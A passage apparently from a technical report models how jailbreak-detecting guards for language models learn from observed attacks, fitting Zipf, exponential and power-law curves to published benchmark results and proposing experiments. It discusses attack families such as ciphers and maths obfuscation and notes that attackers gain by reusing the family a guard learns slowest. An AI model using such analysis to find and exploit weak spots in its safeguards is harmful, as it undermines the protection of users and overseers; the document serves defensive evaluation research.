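In many kinds of data, a few types are very common and a great many are rare. Word frequencies are the standard example, and they roughly follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. Suppose attack families do the same, with

p_k = C × k^−(a+1),

where k is the family's rank, a is a positive number, and C makes the shares add up to 1. A small a means a heavy tail, with many of the attacks coming from rare families.

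The error then follows in three steps.

1. After n attacks, the guard has probably seen the families with a share well above 1/n and probably not those with a share well below it.
2. The boundary lies where C × k^−(a+1) = 1/n, at a rank proportional to n^(1/(a+1)).
3. The total share of all families beyond rank r is proportional to r^−a. Putting the boundary rank in place of r gives an error proportional to n^−a/(1+a).

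With a = 1, the error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. Halving it takes eight times the data with a = 0.5 and about 2,000 times with a = 0.1. Novikov (2026) notes in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that researchers studying assembly and repair work had independently arrived at the same exponent.

For a = 1, the most common family accounts for 61% of attacks, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The table compares this mix with ten equally common families.

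| Observed attacks | Missed, ten equal families | Missed, Zipf with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 21% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 2.2% |

The Zipf curve starts lower because the guard learns the common families almost at once. After 10 attacks, it has almost certainly seen the most common family, but it has only a 6% chance of having seen the tenth most common. From about the 18th attack on, the Zipf curve is higher than the curve for ten equally common families. Expected misses under Zipf keep growing, from about 13 in the first 100 attacks to 138 in the first 10,000, whereas ten equally common families can never cause more than 10.

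A power law can't last forever if the number of families is finite. Hutter shows that the rarest family eventually dominates the sum, and from then on the error falls exponentially. In a test on words from a book, a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but at larger n the error fell faster than the fitted line. With infinitely many families, the error never reaches this exponential stage. Even if the families' shares shrink exponentially with rank, the error falls only like 1/n, and Berend and Kontorovich prove that a suitable choice of shares can make the error fall as slowly as we like.

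A developer can estimate what fraction of new attacks will come from unseen families without knowing how common each family is. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of observed attacks whose family has appeared exactly once. If 7 of 100 observed attacks are the only examples of their families, about 7% of new attacks should come from unseen families. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that the estimate has a small relative error when the distribution of families has a heavy tail, as with Zipf's law. When the tail is light, the estimate can fail, and no other estimator works for every distribution. The estimate also depends on how the developer groups attacks into families.

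### Making the model more realistic

Real guards differ from the memoriser in several ways. The table changes one assumption at a time, always with ten equally common families.

| Change to the model | Missed after 10 attacks | After 30 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 4.2% | 0.003% |
| The guard needs three examples of a family | 93% | 41% | 0.2% |
| The guard catches half the attacks from unseen families | 17% | 2.1% | 0.001% |
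| Each update erases each other known family with a 1% chance | 37% | 11% | 8.3% |
| 2% of the "attacks" in the test set are really harmless | 36% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

If the guard needs three examples of a family instead of one, the error curve starts with a plateau, because hardly any family appears three times in the first ten attacks. The curve then drops steeply. With Zipf frequencies, the plateau is much less visible because common families reach three examples quickly. For a = 1 and large n, the error is about 1.9 times as high as when one example is enough, but the slope on logarithmic axes is the same. The guard needs about 3.5 times as many attacks to reach the same error.

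Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, found this combination of sudden steps and a smooth total in a small neural network. In each of five tasks, the network had to learn to tell whether three hidden positions in a 32-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The task frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and a model calibrated on the first task alone predicted when the network would learn the other four. In the same model with many tasks, the total error follows the a/(1 + a) power law.

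**Transfer between families.** If a guard catches the same share of attacks from every family it hasn't seen, the curve drops by a constant factor but keeps its shape.

Transfer through shared techniques can change the curve much more. Suppose there are ten techniques, and each attack combines two of them, chosen at random from the 45 possible pairs. A guard that memorises pairs still misses 51% of attacks after 30 examples. If it can recognise any pair once it has seen both techniques, even in different attacks, it misses only 0.25%. If *Adversarial Déjà Vu* is right that new attacks recombine earlier techniques, defenders could expect a similar benefit.

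The extra structure can also delay learning. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) object that memorisation alone can't explain how a network generalises. They trained image-style neural networks to classify synthetic data built from several layers of rules. When one layer had Zipf frequencies, the error still eventually fell with the exponent a/(1 + a), but only after a long early phase. In one set-up, the theory predicts that this phase ends at about 625 examples. A developer who stops measuring before then could conclude that more data barely help. In a second task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the Zipf frequencies didn't determine the overall exponent.

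**Forgetting.** If training on new attacks sometimes erases old ones, the miss rate levels off above zero, where the guard forgets families as fast as it learns them. In the simplest version, from Novikov, each time an attack arrives, the guard learns its family with probability w if the family is unknown, and forgets it with probability u if it is known. The miss rate then approaches u/(w + u), however common each family is. For w = 0.9 and u = 0.1, this limit is 10%.

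The table uses a version of the theory that is closer to a real guard, in which training on one family can erase what the guard learned about the others. This affects rare families most, because the guard seldom sees new examples of them. In the long run, a family with a 10% share is unknown to the guard about 8% of the time, but a family with a 0.1% share is unknown 91% of the time. Retraining on all the old and new data together, as Sangfor does, is meant to prevent this.

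Novikov also proves that the expected error never rises if the guard forgets nothing and the mix of attacks stays fixed. If the miss rate rises by more than chance would explain, either the guard has forgotten something it learned or the attacks have changed, as they did in JailbreaksOverTime.

**Wrong labels.** Labelling errors in the test set can keep the measured miss rate above zero even if the guard is perfect. In the last row of the table, 2% of the prompts labelled as attacks are harmless. A perfect guard lets them through, and the experimenter counts them as misses.

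When training labels contain random errors, the guard needs more than one example per family. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a guard that relies on one example per family gets 5% of families wrong. A majority vote over three examples reduces that to 0.7%. If the labeller gets an entire family wrong, the guard's error rate can't fall below that family's share of attacks, however many examples it sees.

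Noise also slows the universal rates. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption that some rule is perfect and measures how far a learner's error exceeds that of the best rule. The rate still depends on the same two trees. For infinite sets of rules, the exponential rate becomes slightly slower than exponential, and 1/n becomes a rate just faster than 1/√n. Finite sets keep the exponential rate. For learners that pick the rule with the fewest errors on the training data, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) finds three possible rates, which are exponential, just faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow.

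An unnoticed floor can badly distort an estimate of the exponent. If the Zipf curve with a = 1 has a floor of 2% added, the measured miss rate is 8.9% after 100 attacks and 2.7% after 10,000. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.26 instead of 0.5, which would imply a = 0.35, a far heavier tail than the real one. Hutter recommends subtracting the floor first, but this requires knowing how high it is.

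### Choosing which families to train on

The analysis so far assumes that training attacks come in the same proportions as the attacks the guard will face. A developer who pays testers to look for particular kinds of jailbreak can choose other proportions. If family k makes up a share p_k of the attacks the guard will face and a share π_k of the training attacks, the expected miss rate after n training attacks is the sum over all families of p_k(1 − π_k)^n.

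Novikov works through an example with four families that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the attacks in deployment.

| Training attacks | Missed with the same proportions as in deployment | Missed with equal shares | Missed with the best shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.5% | 56.2% | 38.7% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

With two training attacks, the best plan is to include none from the two rarest families, but with 20 it is to divide them almost equally among all the families. The calculation assumes that the developer knows which families exist and how common they are, and that every missed attack is equally harmful. The last assumption would fail if the rarest family consisted of requests about biological weapons, and leaving that family out of training would then be a very bad plan.

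### Different causes, the same curve

Novikov concludes that we can't infer a learner's internal structure from its learning curve alone, because three different mechanisms can produce power-law curves that look the same: a long tail of rare situations, differences between learners, and differences in how fast parts of the error shrink during training. He therefore warns against assuming that a power law means a long tail of rare attacks or that an exponential means a few equally common ones.

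The warning is easy to check with numbers. Suppose all attack families are equally common, but some are much harder to learn than others. Within each family, the miss rate falls as e^(−λn), and the learning speed λ varies between families according to a gamma distribution, a standard bell-like or sharply skewed curve for positive quantities. The average over families is then

error(n) = (1 + bn)^(−s),

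where s sets the shape of the distribution and b its scale. With s = 0.5 and b = 2.09, this curve almost coincides with the Zipf curve for a = 1.

| Observed attacks | Zipf frequencies, one example per family | Equal frequencies, different learning speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 | 21% | 21% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.2% |

A developer could not distinguish these curves with any realistic test set, but would need to respond to them differently. In the first case, the developer needs to find rare attacks sooner. In the second, the developer has already found every family and needs a better guard or more examples from the hard families.

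Other explanations are possible. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that a large language model's error falls as training time to the power −1/3 because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, and that the exponent hardly depends on the data. Applying the family-coverage formula to the same curve would give a = 0.5 and imply a long tail that might not exist. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that if a network learns individual items in sudden steps, the steps can add up to any decreasing curve.

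The way researchers process the results can also create a power law. In a predict-then-update experiment, each attack gives only a hit or a miss, so the raw curve from one run is extremely noisy. If the true miss rate at a given point is 5%, measuring it with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 runs. Plotting the average error over all attacks so far gives a much smoother curve, but with ten equally common attack families, averaging turns an exponential decline into one that falls like 10/n, where n is the number of attacks so far. After 100 attacks, the average error is 10%, while the guard's current miss rate is 0.003%.

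An experimenter would need more than a single curve to tell whether rarity or difficulty causes the power law. They could record the miss rate for each family along with the number of examples the guard has seen from it. If rarity is the cause, almost all misses should come from families with few or no examples, whereas if difficulty is the cause, some families will keep getting through after dozens of examples. The experimenter could also train a second guard on equal numbers of attacks from every family, which should remove a power law caused by rarity but not one caused by difficulty.

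## Testing which predicted shape fits the measurements

Learning theory predicts several possible shapes for a guard's learning curve, but published measurements often give exact figures for only one or two points. Very different curves can pass through the same two points, as an experiment in RapidResponseBench shows.

### Three curves through two points

When Peng and colleagues varied the number of synthetic imitations, the fine-tuned guard's ASR was 12% with none and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per family. If k is the number of attempts, all of these curves pass through both points:

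- an exponential, 12% × e^(−0.00222k), the shape that theory predicts when there are a few equally common types of attack;
- a hyperbola, 12% / (1 + 0.00823k), which eventually halves each time the data double;
- a power law, 12% × (1 + k)^(−0.322), the shape that a long tail of rare types produces.

Each curve starts at 12% and has one free constant. For the exponential, solving 12e^(−1000λ) = 1.3 gives λ = ln(12/1.3)/1000 = 0.00222. The same kind of equation gives the constants for the other two curves.

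| Synthetic attempts per family | Exponential | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 6.2% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.02% | 0.47% | 0.91% |

Which curve is right affects how much a developer gains from additional attempts. Under the power law, the first ten attempts cut ASR by more than half, and going from 1,000 to 3,000 cuts the remaining ASR by less than a third. The exponential predicts almost no improvement after ten attempts, but nearly no successful attacks after 3,000.

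Other curves also fit both points, such as 1.3% + 10.7% × e^(−k/20). This curve falls to 1.4% at 100 attempts and never goes below 1.3%. If this curve is correct, a developer would gain almost nothing by generating more than 100.

The paper's two printed figures aren't enough to tell these curves apart, but one more measurement, at 100 attempts, would help a great deal. The three main predictions for that point are at least three percentage points apart, and with the benchmark's 3,400 test attacks, chance would typically move the result by half a point or less. The benchmark's code is public, so anyone with the computing power could make this measurement.

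Even a perfect fit would not confirm the theory behind a curve, because the theories assume independent attacks, whereas all the imitations in a family copy the same example. A power law in k could reflect how quickly the imitating model stops producing new variations rather than how common different attacks are.

### Confidence limits when few attacks succeed

In relative terms, the three curves differ most beyond 1,000 attempts, where successful attacks are rarest and ASR is hardest to measure. Suppose a guard blocks all n attacks in a test. The highest true ASR that would still give this result 5% of the time solves

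(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Each RapidResponseBench test set has 100 attacks per family and target model, which makes p 3.0%. A guard that blocks all 100 could therefore still let through about one attack in 33.

At 3,000 synthetic attempts, the exponential curve predicts an attack success rate (ASR) about one-sixtieth of what the power law predicts. The table shows how many successful attacks each curve predicts at that number of attempts.

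| Test attacks | Exponential | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3,400 | 0.5 | 16 | 31 |

With 100 test attacks, zero successes is the most likely result under all three curves, but the curves are easy to tell apart with 3,400 independent attacks.

The measured endpoint of 1.3% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.7%. Across that interval, the exponent of the power law ranges from 0.28 to 0.37. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the test attacks share a harmful request.

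Zeros also can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and leaving them out biases the average ASR upward. If the true ASR is 0.5% and each run uses 100 attacks, about 61% of runs have no successes, and the remaining runs average 1.3%. The plotted curve then appears to level off above 1% even if the true ASR is still falling. Fitting a binomial model directly to the counts of successes and failures avoids this because it includes the runs with no successes.

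### How averages can imitate a power law

The 12% and 1.3% figures are averages over several attack families, and such an average can follow a power law even when no individual family does.

Suppose there are six families, and the ASR of each starts at 12% and falls exponentially. Halving it takes 1, 2, 5, 15, 80 or 1,600 synthetic attempts, depending on the family. The table compares the families' average ASR with the power law from the first table.

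| Synthetic attempts per family | Average of six exponentials | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| 30 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.62% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, no realistic test could tell the two columns apart. Novikov likewise points out that, in general, measurements must cover a wide range to distinguish a mixture of exponentials from a single exponential.

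The average also doesn't show which attacks still work. After 1,000 attempts in this example, the slowest family still has an ASR of 7.8%, while the ASRs of the other five are close to zero. An attacker who knows this will use the slowest family every time.

The hyperbola has the same ambiguity. If the families' learning speeds follow an exponential distribution, the average of their exponential curves is exactly 1/(1 + ck). This is the gamma mixture from the previous section with s = 1.

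Sangfor's six updates show the effect in real data. Averaged over the six threats, the F1 scores reported by Ming and colleagues rose from 58 to 66, 78, 84, 91, 93 and 98. The average looks like steady learning with diminishing returns mostly because the company chose to add one threat per round. Every threat made its largest single gain in the round devoted to it. For false territorial claims, that round raised the score from 25 to 99.

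### Repeated attacks and altered variants

The theory for random draws is the closest one for new attacks from a known family. Here the family-coverage formula applies to types within a family, such as letter shifts and ASCII codes in the cipher family. It predicts that the attacks that still succeed are mainly of types missing from the observed examples. It would be evidence against the formula if letter-shift attacks kept getting through after the guard had trained on several of them.

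Retraining on one observed example per family removed 99.6% of successful attacks. The same three kinds of curve can all match that figure, so the published curve cannot show which shape is correct. The next table extends all three to more examples, assuming 1,700 test attacks and a starting ASR of 38%, as estimated earlier, so about 646 attacks succeed before retraining.

| Observed examples per family | Exponential | Hyperbola | Power law |
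|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution attacks, 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| In-distribution attacks, 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Variants, 1 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Variants, 5 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| Variants, 25 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

On in-distribution attacks, every curve predicts less than one success by the fifth example, so fitting cannot recover the shape from these data. A weaker guard or harder attacks would produce more successes.

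The variant curve is more useful. At five examples, about nine successes would favour the hyperbola. More than about 15 would be hard to reconcile with any of the three shapes and would suggest that ASR is approaching a floor.

The theory of random draws doesn't cover variants, so no variant curve could contradict it. A testable prediction needs an extra assumption about what the guard learns. If the guard learns the strategy behind an attack, the attack success rate (ASR) on variants should keep falling as the developer observes more examples, though later than the in-distribution ASR. If it learns surface features that the variants lack, their ASR should level off, however many ordinary examples the developer observes. A curve that runs to 25 examples could distinguish these cases if the experimenter plots each attack family separately and records enough successful attacks.

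### Families the guard has not trained on

If a guard memorises attack families, it should miss just as many attacks from a new family until it trains on that family, then suddenly miss fewer. If it learns techniques that families share, it should improve gradually on the new family even before it trains on that family, mainly when its training data add a technique that the new family uses.

Sangfor's results on LogicBreak look more like memorising. Five rounds on other threats cut the miss rate from 44% to 37%. After the round on maths obfuscation, it was 14%. At the average pace of the other five rounds, going from 37% to 14% would have taken about 16 rounds.

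The measurements don't fit a guard that only memorises attacks, because it would have missed the same share in each of the first five rounds. The small improvement could come from shared techniques, a stricter guard or chance, and the miss rate also rose in some rounds. Larger gains on attacks that shared more techniques with those already seen would support the second model, but Sangfor's early gains on maths obfuscation did not follow that pattern.

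Leave-one-family-out tests can't settle the shape either, because any curve can pass through the single point that each provides.

### Why a curve below a mistake bound does not confirm it

Suppose a theorem limits a guard to 10 mistakes, and the guard makes 4 in a year. That result is consistent with the theorem, but it would be equally unsurprising if the true limit were 1,023, or if there were no limit and that year's attackers had few new ideas. A year of data shows the guard's mistakes on only one sequence of prompts, while the bound covers every possible sequence.

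An eleventh mistake would exceed the theorem's proven limit, so one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be false for this guard. Perhaps no candidate rule is right about every prompt, some labels are wrong, or the guard doesn't learn in the way the theorem requires. We usually can't run this check on a fine-tuned guard, because it has no useful proven limit on its mistakes.

Meeting a bound on the average error also doesn't show which shape the error follows. A limit of 50 mistakes allows an average error of up to 5% over 1,000 prompts. A guard that averages 2% is within that bound, but its error could be falling exponentially, as a power law or not at all.

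The memoriser would miss each family exactly once, which is a useful prediction to test because a real detector could miss more or fewer. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained weekly missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, which would be roughly 12 misses in a stream of about 3,900. Most of those jailbreaks drew on 76 different exploits. If each exploit counts as a family, a memoriser would have missed more than 12, unless most of the exploits had already appeared in the first month of labelled data. The detector probably generalised from one exploit to another.

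AdaptiveGuard's stream comes closest to the setting in which theorists prove mistake bounds. Adding up the errors that Yang and colleagues logged would give the cumulative curve that a mistake bound describes, but they instead report detection on 50 held-out prompts per attack type. A classifier that blocks all 50 could still miss almost 6% of such attacks, so a detection curve that reaches 100% on this test doesn't show that the mistakes have stopped.

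### The closest published fit

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no published curve fitted to a guard's error against the number of attacks it had seen. Some papers, such as *Constitutional Classifiers*, report trends. *GuardReasoner* (2025), a paper on a guard that explains its decisions, finds that larger models and more data both help.

The nearest equivalent is a study of probes, which read a model's internal activations. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 32 to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks, including jailbreaks. They wrapped harmful requests in 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one in the same wrapper, so a probe that learned only to recognise wrappers would do no better than guessing. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing "twenty pound"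 notes at home and the harmless one is about "stage money".

Their measure of error is 1 minus AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. They describe the curve as

error(D) = F + (0.5 − F) × D₀/(D + D₀),

where D is the number of labels, F is a floor and D₀ is the number of labels that brings the error halfway from 0.5 to the floor. This is the hyperbola from the first table, placed on top of a floor. Among four functions with one adjustable constant, it fitted best in nine of ten settings, and the exponential won the tenth.

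Wu and Wei also tried replacing D and D₀ with D^g and D₀^g, which makes the curve more gradual when g is below 1. For jailbreaks, the best g was 0.94, with a 90% interval of 0.88 to 1.01. That interval includes 1, so the plain hyperbola was good enough. For harmful requests without wrappers, g was only 0.42. The shape evidently depends on the task, so a developer can't safely assume that a shape fitted to one dataset will fit another.

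The formula also becomes less reliable near the floor. For the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, the table compares the number of labels the formula predicts are needed with the number the researchers found were needed. The middle column is calculated from their published constants for jailbreaks.

| Target error | Labels according to the formula | Labels needed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
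| 0.20 | 580 | 540 |
| 0.15 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| 0.10 | 3,400 | 20,000 |

The formula does well at first but then underestimates the number of labels needed by a factor of six, because close to the error floor, a small mistake in estimating the floor greatly changes the predicted number. For the same reason, extrapolating to more data had mixed success across the tasks. Fits to results with up to 100,000 labels predicted the error at a million labels to within 0.02 in only 52% of cases for this type of probe.

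The researchers repeated the fit on the miss rate at a false positive rate of 1%, a measure closer to what a guard's developer needs. The fit typically deviated from the measurements by 2 to 6 percentage points. Errors of that size are too large to distinguish an ASR of 1% from one of 0.5%.

These curves count labels rather than observed attacks. The same wrappers also appear in training and testing, so the result covers only new requests in familiar wrappers. When harmful and harmless requests shared the same wrappers, even the largest model needed hundreds of labels to reach an error of 0.20. This supports the earlier suspicion that AdaptiveGuard learned so quickly partly by blocking formats, although twins that differ by only a few words are a harder test than ordinary traffic.

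### An experiment that could decide

With more points, the two-series test proposed earlier for saturation could also be used to distinguish between the curves. The first series would use one observed attack per family and 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 imitations. The second would use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 observed attacks and 1,000 imitations in total. Spacing the counts logarithmically puts points where the candidate curves differ, including the early part, which RapidResponseBench combines into a single step at its first observed example.

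**Repeated draws.** The experimenter should repeat each setting with different observed attacks, because a guard's performance may depend heavily on which example it happens to see. Suppose ASR averages 3% but has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between choices of example. If s is that standard deviation, r the number of draws and n the number of fresh test attacks per draw, the variance of the average is

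s²/r + p(1 − p)/(rn).

With one draw and 1,000 test attacks, the standard error is 2.1 points. Using 10,000 test attacks reduces it only to 2.0, but using ten draws with 1,000 test attacks each reduces it to 0.7. More draws would probably improve many published curves more than bigger test sets would.

The two series have 12 distinct settings, so ten draws of each would take 120 training runs. Anthropic reports that retraining a guard takes 30 to 40 minutes, so these runs would take 60 to 80 hours, not counting evaluation.

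After each run, the experimenter resets the threshold to keep the false positive rate fixed, using benign prompts that the guard hasn't trained on. These should include harmless requests in the same ciphers, languages and role-play formats as the attacks. The set has to be large. At a target rate of 0.1%, 10,000 prompts produce only about ten false positives, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

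**Enough test attacks.** The number required depends on which curves the experimenter wants to separate. Suppose one curve predicts an ASR of p₀ and another predicts p₁. For an 80% chance of rejecting the first at the 5% level when the second is true, the test needs about

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

independent attacks.

| Curves to separate | Synthetic attempts | Predicted ASR | Test attacks needed |
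|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola and power law | 100 | 6.6% and 2.7% | about 260 |
| Exponential and hyperbola | 100 | 9.6% and 6.6% | about 700 |
| Power law and hyperbola | 3,000 | 0.91% and 0.47% | about 3,000 |

Those numbers are for one curve, and separate curves for six families would need up to 18,000 attacks in total. Reusing harmful requests raises the number further. If each request appears in 30 attacks and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.05, the experimenter needs 2.45 times as many attacks, or about 7,300 per family. Wu and Wei had 36,000 test examples for jailbreaks, but these came from about 1,800 pairs of requests, with each request in ten wrappers.

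Most of this testing takes little work for an input guard, because retraining the guard doesn't change how the target model answers. The experimenter can run every attack once without a guard and record which ones succeed. Each new guard then only has to classify the successful attacks, and nobody needs to generate or judge the answers again.

The experiment needs attacks that leave the guard room to improve. If a guard blocks nearly everything after one example, the experiment will have the same problem as the in-distribution curve. Many public safety datasets are too easy in this way. Wu and Wei found 14 on which word counts alone separated the two labels with an AUC of at least 0.70. Their probe reached 0.90 or more on half of those 14 with 32 labels.

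The experimenter should fit a curve to each family's results for up to 300 imitations and record what it predicts for 1,000 and 3,000 before measuring those points. A curve with more constants will always fit the early points at least as well, so the later points are a fairer test. If each family's curve turns out to be exponential and only their average follows a power law, the developer should work on the slowest family.

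Cumulative mistakes need a separate experiment. JailbreaksOverTime has dated prompts from February to December 2023, so an experimenter could run a guard on them in their original order and in, say, 20 random orders, giving it the correct label after every prompt. Shuffling keeps the same attacks but removes the trend over time. If cumulative misses level off in the random orders but keep rising in the original one, the changing mix of attacks is responsible. If they keep rising in both, the cause could be rare exploits or hard ones, and the per-family counts suggested in the previous section would distinguish between them.
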